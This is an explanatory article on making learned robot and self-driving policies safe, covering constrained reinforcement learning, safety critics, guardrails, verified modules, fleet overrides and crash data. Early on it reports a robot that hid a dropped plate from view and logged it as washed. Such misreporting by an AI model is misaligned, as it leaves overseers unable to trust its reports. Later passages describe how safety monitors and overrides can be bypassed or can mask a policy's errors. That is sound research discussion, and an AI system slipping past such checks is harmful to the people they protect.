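Levine also argues that broad training data is better than specialised data, even for a narrow job. He thinks a company that wants only a warehouse robot should also collect data on putting away cutlery in kitchens, because those skills will help the robot handle unusual cases in the warehouse. He compares this to machine translation, where a general language model is a better starting point than a dedicated translation system. By contrast, a robot that makes a million identical welds a month learns little from them. Levine's argument for broad data is an informed prediction, and he has a stake in it because his company builds general-purpose models. He cites no experiment that compares broad and narrow training for a warehouse robot.

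Some of Levine's own examples show how unreliable a robot's common sense is. One robot could not open the cutlery drawer, so it put the utensils in the oven. Another dropped a plate on the floor, drove until the plate was out of view and recorded it as washed. Levine compares these mistakes to a child's, but a plastic spatula in an oven can start a fire. He says robots have yet to demonstrate that they can use common sense to correct such mistakes. He told The Peterman Post that safety is probably "one of the harder ends of the problem". He does not expect it to block deployment, because companies can begin with tasks, places and hardware where mistakes do little harm.

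### Penalties and cost limits

Experience does not teach a policy to be safe unless something in training distinguishes safe outcomes from unsafe ones. *SafeVLA-Bench* tested fifteen vision-language-action models (VLAs) that completed more than 90 per cent of their simulated tabletop tasks, and each broke a safety rule in 18 to 28 per cent of its runs. In simulated kitchens, nine policies broke a rule in 38 to 56 per cent of the runs they completed. Many of these violations are probably minor, since moving an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 mm breaks a rule, but they show that a policy can learn to finish a task without learning to do it safely.

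The simplest remedy is to subtract a safety penalty from the reward, so the policy receives *r* − λ*c* at each step, where *r* is the original reward, *c* measures the severity of any violation and λ is a weight. Choosing λ is difficult. If a robot can fetch a cup by pushing through clutter, going around it or waiting for someone to clear it, the value of λ affects which option earns the most reward.

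| | Task reward | Safety cost | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.6 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 10 | 8 | **9.2** | 5.2 | −6 |
| Go around | 9 | 3 | 8.7 | **7.2** | 3 |
| Wait | 6 | 0.5 | 5.95 | 5.7 | **5** |

If the engineers can accept a cost of 3, they want the robot to go around. It will learn to do so only if λ is between 0.2 and 1.2, a range they can't know before training.

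*Constrained reinforcement learning* lets them set the acceptable cost instead. The goal is to find the policy π that maximises the expected total reward *J<sub>r</sub>*(π) subject to *J<sub>c</sub>*(π) ≤ *b*, where *J<sub>c</sub>*(π) is the expected total cost and *b* is the budget. The usual method turns this into

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of { *J<sub>r</sub>*(π) − λ(*J<sub>c</sub>*(π) − *b*) }.

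Here λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the algorithm adds η(*J<sub>c</sub>* − *b*) to λ, where η is a small step size, but never lets λ fall below zero. In the example, if λ starts at 0.1, the robot pushes through the clutter and exceeds the budget by 5. With η = 0.1, λ rises to 0.6. The robot then goes around at a cost of 3, which equals the budget, so λ stops changing.

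However, the budget limits only the average cost. A policy meets a budget of 3 if every run has a cost of 3, but also if 99 runs in 100 have a cost of 0 and the other has a cost of 300. Hu and colleagues, who built the VLSA filter, object that this kind of reinforcement learning usually makes safety a soft objective instead of a hard constraint, and that retraining is expensive and hard to apply to existing models.

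### Safety fine-tuning of vision-language-action models

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to a VLA that could already search for objects and pick them up in simulated homes. They drew on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and included five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, fragile objects close together, precariously balanced objects and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each step that broke a safety rule generally added 1 to the cost. They set the cost limit at 20 per cent of the cost that the same model reached when fine-tuned for task success alone.

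| Success rate and average cost per run | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Total cost across the three tasks was 83.6 per cent lower than with the task reward alone, while the average success rate rose from 78 to 81 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tried several other fixed penalties, but none that stayed within the budget matched the success rate of the adjustable multiplier.

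One useful test of the broad-experience argument kept the training method but used simple one-room scenes without the five hazards. On the object-finding task, the safety cost rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell from 86.5 to 64.5 per cent. Training in varied, hazardous scenes therefore improved both results, although the test does not separate the effect of the hazards from that of the larger homes.

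The policy also stayed fairly safe in scenes designed to make the task practically impossible. Its average cost there was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the model trained only on task reward, which kept colliding with things. Unfamiliar colours caused more trouble, raising the average cost in the fetching task to 15.3. The researchers also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot but published only videos, without success or violation rates.

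*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, September 2026) proposed a successor based on the worst moment of a run instead of its total cost. A second network, the *safety critic*, estimates the smallest safety margin still to come, as the network in Tabbara and colleagues' filter does. When the estimate is comfortably positive, training improves only the task reward. Otherwise, training ignores the reward and adjusts the policy's action to raise the estimate. The critic is needed only in training, and the finished robot runs a single policy with no override. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a related method, SORL, in which the critic estimates the probability of future failure.

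The critic needs a safety score for every camera image, and scoring them all by hand would take too long. Tayal and Nambi instead had a vision-language model answer several questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle was and whether the robot was heading towards it. They weighted the answers, added them up, and calibrated the total against one label per run, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened.

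They tested the method in five simulated environments and counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any safety violation. The new policy's success rate was 9 to 20 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's, and its penalty for violations was 21 to 74 per cent lower. Even so, it succeeded in only 68 per cent of runs in its best environment and 32 per cent in its worst.

In one comparison, with a small wheeled robot, SafeVLA succeeded in 34 per cent of runs, with a cost of 14.6. Using the new critic as an ordinary penalty, with an adjustable multiplier, reduced the cost to 7.8, but success stayed about the same, at 33 per cent. Switching between the two training goals raised success to 54 per cent and reduced the cost slightly more, to 6.9. Most of the safety gain therefore came from the new critic, while the switching mainly kept the robot from being needlessly cautious.

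Developers can also fine-tune a VLA on examples labelled safe or unsafe. *SafeVLA-Bench* did this with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred behaviour more likely and rejected behaviour less likely. On one group of tabletop tasks, the share of safe runs by π<sub>0.5</sub> rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, which means about one run in eleven still broke a rule.

### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

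A robot that recovers well from mistakes may need an override less often. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), which announces a VLA of the same name, describes a way to teach recovery. Imitation alone leaves the robot unprepared for the situations that its own small errors create. The company's method, Recap, therefore also trains on corrections from a human operator who takes over when the robot goes wrong, and on the robot's unaided attempts, including the failures.

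Copying failed attempts would teach the robot to repeat them, so the method first has to identify which actions helped. Every step earns a reward of −1, and a failed run ends with a large penalty. A separate network learns to predict *V*, the total future reward from any situation. For a run that will succeed, *V* is minus the number of steps remaining. The *advantage* of a sequence of *N* actions is the reward earned during it plus the change in *V*. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 100 steps left. If it has 80 left after ten steps, the advantage is −10 + (−80) − (−100) = 10. If it instead crumples the shirt and has 130 left after ten steps, the advantage is −40.

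The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Operators' corrections always get a positive label. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, so it favours the kind of action that helped. The method can also trace a failure to an earlier cause. A robot that grips an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle may not fail until it tries to insert the holder, but Physical Intelligence explains that the robot should learn to change its grip. A policy could not learn this kind of earlier correction solely from an override that intervenes just before a collision.

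Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, used a real two-armed robot to compare the final policy with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. On the hardest tasks, folding mixed laundry and making espresso, the final policy completed more than twice as many tasks per hour and failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except mixed laundry. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

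This is strong evidence that practice makes a robot more reliable, but much weaker evidence that it makes a robot safer. The reward has no separate term for unsafe behaviour. Human raters counted a damaged box as a failure, but a robot that swung its arm close to someone and still finished in time would lose no reward. Amin and colleagues found that most failures in box assembly were timeouts. They also tested each policy in the setting where it had practised.

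The policy also did not always start a recovery on its own. During a 13-hour espresso run, the robot sometimes spilled coffee grounds and wiped them up, but Levine told The Peterman Post that a person updated its instructions about every five minutes and told it when to clean. More fundamentally, the method learns from failures that have already happened, which is acceptable when a robot crumples hundreds of shirts but not when the failures would burn people.

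### The case for separate guardrails

Kim, Chen and colleagues take the opposing view in a February 2026 position paper, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They argue that safety cannot rest entirely on a *foundation model* (a large network pretrained on broad data, such as the one inside a VLA) or on a single mechanism outside it. They propose a set of monitors and two gates. A decision gate rejects unsuitable plans, and an action gate changes or blocks unsafe motor commands. Neither gate shares parameters or training objectives with the model it checks. Kim and colleagues report no experiments of their own, so their premises have to be judged on other evidence.

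Recordings of real-world operation rarely contain catastrophic failures, so a policy trained on them has little opportunity to learn about the worst ones. Developers can stage hazards in simulation instead, and SafeVLA's results show that this works. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on safety costs that a video model predicts for imagined actions, so nobody has to stage the accident. Both methods depend on what the simulation or the video model can represent, and SafeVLA's scenes covered five kinds of hazard that its designers had listed. Tayal and Nambi also acknowledge that their critic needs enough experience close to the safety limit, which is hard to collect where unsafe events are very rare.

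A guardrail that learns from data has the same shortage of catastrophes to train on as a single policy. A hand-written rule needs no examples, but someone must have foreseen the danger. Whichever design a developer chooses, showing by direct testing that the rate of serious failures is below ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

Kim and colleagues also argue that safety requirements change after training. A family might have a baby and want the robot to stay out of the nursery. With a separate guardrail, an engineer can add the nursery to a list of forbidden areas in minutes. Retraining takes much longer. Each round of fine-tuning for π\*<sub>0.6</sub> used about 200 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor and hundreds of attempts by the robot. The family could tell a VLA to avoid the nursery, but nothing would force it to comply.

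This is an advantage of guardrails, although a robot whose policy has never trained with the new rule may get stuck at the nursery door until someone retrains it.

Finally, the paper points out that training makes unsafe actions rarer but doesn't create a boundary that the policy cannot cross. When the policy chooses an unsafe action, nothing stops the command from reaching the motors. In experiments, SafeVLA still averaged nearly two rule-breaking steps per object search, and its successor also broke rules in every environment. A gate in front of the motors does create a boundary, but like any safety filter, it relies on accurate sensors and a complete definition of danger.

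### Where the guardrail also needs learned judgement

Kim and colleagues concede that filters for physical safety cannot infer when context makes a knife handover dangerous. They address this with the decision gate, which can use language and vision models to judge whether a plan is appropriate.

That answer brings back many of the weaknesses the guardrail was meant to avoid. The paper itself lists them. Models that judge plans can make things up, and they become less reliable in unfamiliar situations. They may share training data with the policy they check, so both can make the same mistake. Large ones may also respond too slowly, in which case the action gate has to slow or restrict the robot while it waits.

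End-to-end policies pose a further problem, which the paper describes in an appendix. A VLA that outputs motor commands directly produces no plan to inspect, so the robot bypasses the decision gate. Safety then depends mostly on the action gate, with help from signals of the policy's uncertainty, and the paper acknowledges that this gives only limited protection against bad decisions. If such a robot confidently hands someone a knife with the blade facing them, the guardrail will probably not stop it. For this kind of hazard, the quality of the policy's training matters more than the guardrail.

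In the paper's best example, which is hypothetical, a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its gripper. In the proposed design, a learned monitor recognises the hazard and increases the distance the robot must keep from the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre. A simple action gate enforces that distance, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away. The design still fails if the monitor does not recognise that the pan is hot.

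### One policy with a small part that engineers can verify

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (June 2026) built a similar division into the policy itself. Their design, FEARL, has a large Controller that condenses camera images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small Safety module receives this list and readings from simple sensors, such as a laser range finder, and chooses the robot's action. The Safety module has only two layers of 32 units, so existing software can analyse it mathematically, which is impossible for a whole VLA.

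The engineers write each safety rule in terms of the simple sensors. A rule might forbid driving forward when the range finder shows an obstacle just ahead. The software searches for combinations of sensor readings *s* and context *z* where the Safety module satisfies every rule. Because the search covers all possible values of *z*, the result holds even if the Controller completely misinterprets the scene. The guarantee is statistical, with a target of 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region is unsafe.

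Outside the certified region, a run-time shield checks each action and replaces any that would break a rule. FEARL therefore still has an override, but engineers can switch it off wherever they have certified the policy.

| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Success, no shield → shield | Violations, no shield → shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
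| Indoor navigation, custom Controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor navigation, VLA Controller | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The shield removed every violation and usually lowered the success rate only slightly. With a VLA, however, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the policy had violated a rule in fewer than 3 per cent of runs. The VLA version also had a larger certified region than the custom one, yet the shield replaced its actions about nine times as often. Corsi and colleagues explain that interventions depend on the size of the uncertified region, how often the robot enters it and what actions it proposes there.

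They then ran an indoor policy on a real wheeled robot without retraining it. With the shield on, the robot reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of 18 runs and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded just as often but collided in 27.8 per cent of runs, although this policy design had rarely broken a rule in simulation. The real task differed somewhat from the simulated one, because the robot had no overhead view of the room. Eighteen runs are also too few to establish a low collision rate, since a robot that collides in 15 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 18 without a collision.

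FEARL's rules can cover only what its simple sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass that should not be placed near the edge of a table, because the robot would need camera images to recognise the glass. The knife poses the same problem, since a range finder can measure how far away the person's hand is but not which way the blade points. The large Controller would have to learn to turn the knife round, and the verified module could not check that it had.

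## What self-driving fleets and commercial robots use

Self-driving companies now largely agree about training. Waymo, Tesla, Wayve, General Motors (GM) and Nvidia all describe systems that learn the whole process of turning sensor data into a planned trajectory, which puts all five in the bottom row of the two-by-two grid of designs. They disagree about what should be able to reject that trajectory.

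A person ready to take the wheel is also an override, so the table lists human supervision separately from software.

| Company | Task policy | Separate software check | Person ready to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Trained jointly; also outputs readable objects and road features | Validation layer, at least partly learned | Not in the car |
| GM (published design) | Trained jointly; also outputs readable object tracks and a map | Guardrails on physics, drivable space and safety margins | Depends on the product |
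| Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz | End-to-end network | Classical driving system that can take over | Yes |
| Tesla | End-to-end network | Unclear from public descriptions | Yes in customers' cars, no in some robotaxis |
| Wayve | End-to-end network | Learned safety components of uncertain independence | Yes |

### Waymo's validation layer

In December 2025, Waymo described a car with two networks that interpret the scene and a third that plans. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data quickly enough to deal with sudden hazards. A vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the next lane is clear, a distance rule would let the car through, while the vision-language model can prompt it to turn around. A network called the World Decoder uses both interpretations to predict what other road users will do and to plan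 the car's trajectory.

The networks pass each other learned embeddings, but they also output ordinary lists of objects and road features. The embeddings preserve details for the planner that a list of boxes would lose, while engineers can check the lists. Waymo had also built a research model called EMMA as a single large network, but found that it reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

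The December post mentioned a separate layer that verifies planned trajectories but did not explain how it worked. In August 2026, Waymo called this layer an "AI-based safety system". It checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The override is therefore at least partly learned, although some of the limits it enforces may be hand-written. Waymo may have changed the layer between the two posts, or only described it more fully in the second.

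A learned checker can judge situations that fixed rules leave out, but it can also make mistakes in unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how independent Waymo's checker is. According to the December post, the World Decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the checker relies mainly on those signals, a pedestrian the decoder misses will be absent from both the plan and the check. Neither post gives the share of trajectories the checker rejects or explains what the car does after a rejection, so outsiders can't tell how much of Waymo's safety comes from the override.

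### GM, Nvidia and Mercedes

GM published a similar design in *Compound AI* in March 2026 (Agarwal, 2026). Shared encoders turn sensor data into embeddings. One branch decodes these into object tracks and a map that people can read, and another plans a trajectory from both the embeddings and the decoded outputs. Training passes errors in the trajectory back to the encoders. At run time, guardrails check each trajectory against physical limits, the drivable area and safety margins. GM plans to derive all its products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, from this one system.

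Agarwal argues that putting guardrails around an opaque network makes it safer but leaves engineers struggling to explain its mistakes. GM's readable outputs are meant to address this problem. However, the guardrails can use the same decoded tracks as the planner, so they may share its blind spots, as Waymo's layer may. Agarwal compares the design with its rivals only qualitatively, so it is not yet clear how well it works.

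Joint training can also make the interfaces between modules harder to read. Bosch, a car parts supplier, has a design with separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning that engineers can train together. Its technology chief, Mathias Pillin, presented the design at a Vienna conference in autumn 2025 and said one advantage was that the interfaces adapt during training. But once they adapt, they may no longer carry information in a form people understand. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that such systems need a middle layer that people can "wiretap".

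Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz avoid some of this dependence by running a classical stack of conventional modules and rules beside the learned end-to-end stack that does most of the driving in their joint system. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that an evaluator chooses between them. The classical stack drives when the evaluator's confidence that the learned stack can handle a situation is too low. Nvidia's *Self-Driving Safety Report* also recommends diversity and redundancy more generally, in computers, sensors and software.

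This arrangement resembles Simplex, with an advanced controller, a simpler fallback and a switch. It depends on the switch detecting when the learned stack can't handle a situation, and a network can be wrong while reporting high confidence. The fallback is also a concern, because the situations that lower confidence are often unusual ones that hand-written rules cover badly. The classical stack can still help if it only has to slow down and keep its distance, which is much easier than completing the trip.

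Mercedes has not committed to one design. In September 2026 it signed a production agreement to put Wayve's end-to-end system in its cars within two years (Lambert 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*).

### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla went furthest in removing hand-written code. According to *Tesla FSD Production Deployment* (kvynlim, 2026), an unofficial technical report, version 12 of Tesla's FSD software replaced about 300,000 lines of C++ with neural networks in early 2024, leaving 2,000 to 3,000 lines that only start and manage the networks. If that is right, the remaining code had little room for a substantial rule-based check on the planned path, though the car could still have a learned check or a separate emergency-braking system. Tesla's public explanations focus on the benefits of joint training, such as avoiding a poorly defined interface between perception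 and planning.

Wayve, a London company, also trains a single network, but designs it to work with many combinations of sensors. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes how the system produces a "safety map" of the unfolding traffic situation and uses it to identify safe paths. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and in 2024 the company wrote about training an "Emergency Reflex" in simulation. Understanding AI could find no details of how the safety expert works, so the sub-system could be a true override or just another part of the task policy.

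This uncertainty also makes customers uncomfortable. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the most advanced available but told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

For now, most cars that use either company's software have a human override. Tesla's customers must supervise FSD and remain legally responsible for the car. Wayve and Uber opened a public robotaxi service in London on 3 September 2026 with fifteen cars, each with a supervisor in the driver's seat. When CBS News tested one for *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, the car got stuck in a narrow passage and the supervisor had to drive.

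### Slow reasoning and fast movement in robots

Robots with arms and legs usually combine a slow network that plans the task with a fast one that moves the body. A large network that interprets instructions cannot run hundreds of times a second on a robot's own computer, and a network small enough to run that fast holds less general knowledge.

Google's Gemini Robotics 2 family, released in August 2026, uses separate models for planning and movement. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture*, the reasoning model, ER 2, runs in the cloud and outputs only text and calls to software functions. To clear a desk, for example, it processes camera images, selects the next step and calls a function to carry it out. In streaming mode it accepts at most one image per second. A vision-language-action model turns each step into movements, and a smaller version of that model can run on the robot.

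Success rates in Google's evaluations still vary widely by task. A humanoid with dexterous hands succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in and 44 per cent of attempts to tie a rubbish bag. These figures measure whether the robot finished the task, not how often it did something dangerous.

The humanoid maker Figure has added a third layer for balance. *The 3-Layer System 0/1/2 Architecture* (2026) gives the following details of Helix 02, the version Figure introduced in January 2026.

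| Layer | What it does | Updates per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction | 7–9 | 7 billion |
| System 1 | Turns camera images and joint readings into joint commands | 200 | Not disclosed |
| System 0 | Balances and coordinates the whole body | 1,000 | 10 million |

Each layer runs at its own rate. System 2 updates its guidance every 110 to 140 milliseconds, and a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 11 to 14 centimetres in that time. If someone reaches in front of the hand, System 1 has to respond without waiting for new guidance.

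The slower layers send commands to the faster ones, and System 0 turns those commands into stable movement. This arrangement does not automatically make any layer a safety override, and it does not require System 0 to veto dangerous commands. As in Brooks's robots, the lower layers keep running when a higher one is late, so if System 2 slows down, System 1 can continue with the latest guidance it received. That works well while the scene stays the same, but the guidance becomes a hazard if a child has since walked into the room.

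Other companies keep more of the lower layers hand-designed. Boston Dynamics combines learned policies with controllers that optimise the robot's motion using a physical model. Agility Robotics describes its whole-body controller, Motor Cortex, as an "always-on safety layer". *The 3-Layer System 0/1/2 Architecture* argues that, for safety purposes, a learned policy that can fall back on a classical controller is very different from one that can't. Figure has not disclosed what Helix 02 does if System 1 fails.

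### Protective stops

Industrial safety standards require robots to have a way of stopping that does not depend on the task software. ISO 10218, the main international standard, revised in 2025, requires an emergency stop that a person can press and a protective stop that safety sensors can trigger. For instance, a laser scanner can halt a robot arm when someone comes too close. Google's reasoning model can refuse dangerous instructions, but *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* points out that such refusals cannot replace certified safety hardware or an independent physical safety controller.

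One reason to keep the stop separate is that its reliability is easier to demonstrate. Performance level d, a common requirement for these safety functions, allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence, by testing alone, that a neural network meets this rate, engineers would need about three million failure-free hours, which would take a hundred robots running day and night more than three years. For a simple safety circuit, engineers can calculate the failure rate from the reliability of its components and how they back each other up.

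One method in the standards sets a minimum distance between a person and a moving robot. In simplified form, the distance is

*S* = *v*<sub>p</sub>(*t*<sub>r</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*t*<sub>r</sub> + *b* + *c*,

where *v*<sub>p</sub> is the person's speed, *v*<sub>r</sub> the robot's speed, *t*<sub>r</sub> the time the robot takes to react, *t*<sub>s</sub> the time it then takes to stop, *b* its braking distance and *c* an allowance for the person's reach and for measurement errors. Engineers usually assume that the person walks at 1.6 m/s. Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 m. With an allowance of 0.2 m, it must start to stop when the person is about 1.1 m away.

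A robot that kept that distance could not hand someone a towel. Another method permits contact, provided that the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. A sharp object generally rules this method out, and engineers are supposed to identify such objects in a risk assessment before the robot starts work. Such an assessment is practical for an arm that always handles the same component, but much harder for a general-purpose robot that may pick up a towel one minute and a knife the next.

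An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely when its motors lose power and its brakes engage, but a humanoid may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Before its power is cut, a humanoid needs time to sit or kneel, using a controller that still works. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

### The crash record of Waymo and Tesla

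Waymo has by far the larger driverless record. Antena 3's *Robotaxi a început să circule la Londra* reports that the company's June 2026 figures cover more than 220 million miles. Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer that caused any injury. By October, the total had passed 270 million miles, according to Virgilio's *Esistono scorciatoie AI per la guida autonoma?*.

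Waymo calculated those percentages itself, but other work supports a large reduction. Kusano and colleagues, who also worked for Waymo, found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, is more independent. In July 2026 it published a study of 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, which Antena 3 describes as confirming the company's data.

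Tesla's cars had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, about as far as Waymo's drive in a day, according to Electrek. The table shows how many crashes, injuries and deaths human drivers would have over each distance, at the average rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Expected at average human rates | Tesla, 380,000 miles | Waymo, 270 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 0.7 | 513 |
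| Reported injuries | 0.3 | 208 |
| Deaths | 0.004 | 2.9 |

Tesla's driverless cars have driven too few miles to show whether they are safer than human drivers. A fleet that injured people at three times the human rate would have about a 42 per cent chance of completing 380,000 miles without an injury. When the service began in 2025, Koopman wrote in *Tesla robotaxi deployment in Austin* that a fleet of 10 or 20 cars should have no serious losses in its first year even if it drives only as well as an average person.

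Waymo's cars have driven far enough for injuries to be measured well, but an average human driver would cause only about three deaths over the same distance. The number of deaths therefore gives only a rough estimate of Waymo's fatality rate.

Tesla has far more data from supervised driving. Its total passed 10 billion miles in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026). In those miles, a person could take over before a mistake became a crash. A low crash rate could mean that the software seldom errs, or that drivers usually catch its errors. Drivers may also become less attentive as the software improves, so the crash rate for driver and software together does not measure how safely either would drive alone.

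The US regulator NHTSA collects crash reports from both companies, but these are counts of incidents, not crash rates. Its reporting order also sets a lower threshold for automated driving systems than for driver assistance, so a minor collision that a robotaxi company must report may not be reportable for a customer's Tesla running FSD. Comparing the raw totals would make driverless cars look worse than they are.

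### Why these rates cannot isolate the architecture

Even accurate crash rates for both fleets would not show which architecture is safer, because the fleets differ in other ways. Waymo combines cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras and avoids such maps. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, considers detailed maps a mistake because roads keep changing. If Waymo's cars crash less often at night, the reason could be lidar, the validation layer or better training.

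The companies also drive in different places and at different times. Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week in 11 cities. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that in October 2026 Tesla's Austin robotaxis stopped at 11 pm, while Waymo's could run 24 hours a day. Suppose two fleets use the same software, and their cars crash once per million miles by day and three times per million miles by night. If one fleet drives only by day, it would have one crash per million miles, while a fleet that drives half its miles at night would have two.

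Waymo reduces this problem by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same areas. That comparison can show that the complete Waymo service is safer than human driving there, but it can't isolate the effect of the validation layer because it includes no Waymo cars without that layer.

Waymo's architecture also changed while the miles accumulated. The insurance institute's study ends in 2024, a year before Waymo described its current design. When Yoshida asked in autumn 2025 whether Waymo was moving to end-to-end AI, Koopman replied that such a robotaxi would be "a completely different vehicle". He considered any claim that the old safety data carried over to it "really suspect". That is somewhat too strong if the sensors, maps and checks stay the same, because they also contribute to safety. But the first 100 million miles are weaker evidence about a new task policy than about the policy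 used to drive them.

An override can also hide the task policy's mistakes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Motional, a robotaxi company, found an example while testing CW-Net, a method for explaining a learned planner's decisions. CW-Net adds a layer of understandable concepts, such as "close to cyclist", that the planner must use to choose its next action. Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026) reports that, on a private test track, the car repeatedly stopped as it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver believed that the planner had recognised the danger. The explanation showed that it had not. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and the emergency brake had stopped the car at close range each time.

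A crash count would have recorded every one of those runs as a success. That is correct for the cyclist, who was not hit, but it would badly mislead engineers deciding whether to trust the planner, because the brake might not work as well at higher speed or on a wet road.

Companies could separate these effects with data they probably already collect. Each time an override acts, they could simulate the same moment without it and estimate whether the car would have crashed. They could then publish how many interventions occurred per million miles, how many prevented a likely crash and how many were unnecessary. The results would depend on the quality of the simulation, but they would reveal much more about the override than a comparison between Waymo and Tesla does.

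### The dispute of August 2026

On 26 August 2026, Waymo published ten lessons from its driverless miles. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, wrote that pure end-to-end networks can fail in ways people cannot understand, and called Waymo's independent validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars at scale. He told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, has no refresh button.

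In the same post, Waymo criticises the older modular approach, describing collections of small specialised models as "modular spaghetti" and recommending fewer, larger ones. It objects to removing the check, not to joint training. It also argues that cameras alone are not enough and that improving a driver-assistance product until it can drive alone is a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read these passages as an attack on Tesla, which the post never names.

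Thirumalai said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard. The company has not published the comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how large the shortfall was or whether a rival's network would do better. Axios also noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has more driverless experience than anyone else.

Axios named Tesla, Wayve and the self-driving truck developer Waabi as companies going further with end-to-end systems. It did not quote replies from them, but all three had explained their positions in other interviews and talks that year.

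In February 2026, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, called self-driving an AI problem and not a sensor problem, because "the cameras have enough information already", according to Finviz. Musk later said that the main obstacle to longer hours in Austin was making sure that the cars did not run over pets that were hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. This example tests Elluswamy's claim, because better AI could find a kitten that is faintly visible in the image, but only a better camera or another type of sensor would help if the kitten is not visible at all. This part of the dispute is about sensing rather than overrides, since a company could add lidar to an end-to-end network without adding an override.

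Before Waymo's post appeared, Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its developers did not predict. Human drivers stay safe, he said, because they become more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. This is a good argument against relying on rules alone, but adding a rule does not remove the network's learned caution. A brittle rule causes harm by stopping the car unnecessarily or choosing a bad fallback, and developers can measure how often that happens. The criticism is also weaker against Waymo's validation layer if that layer can learn.

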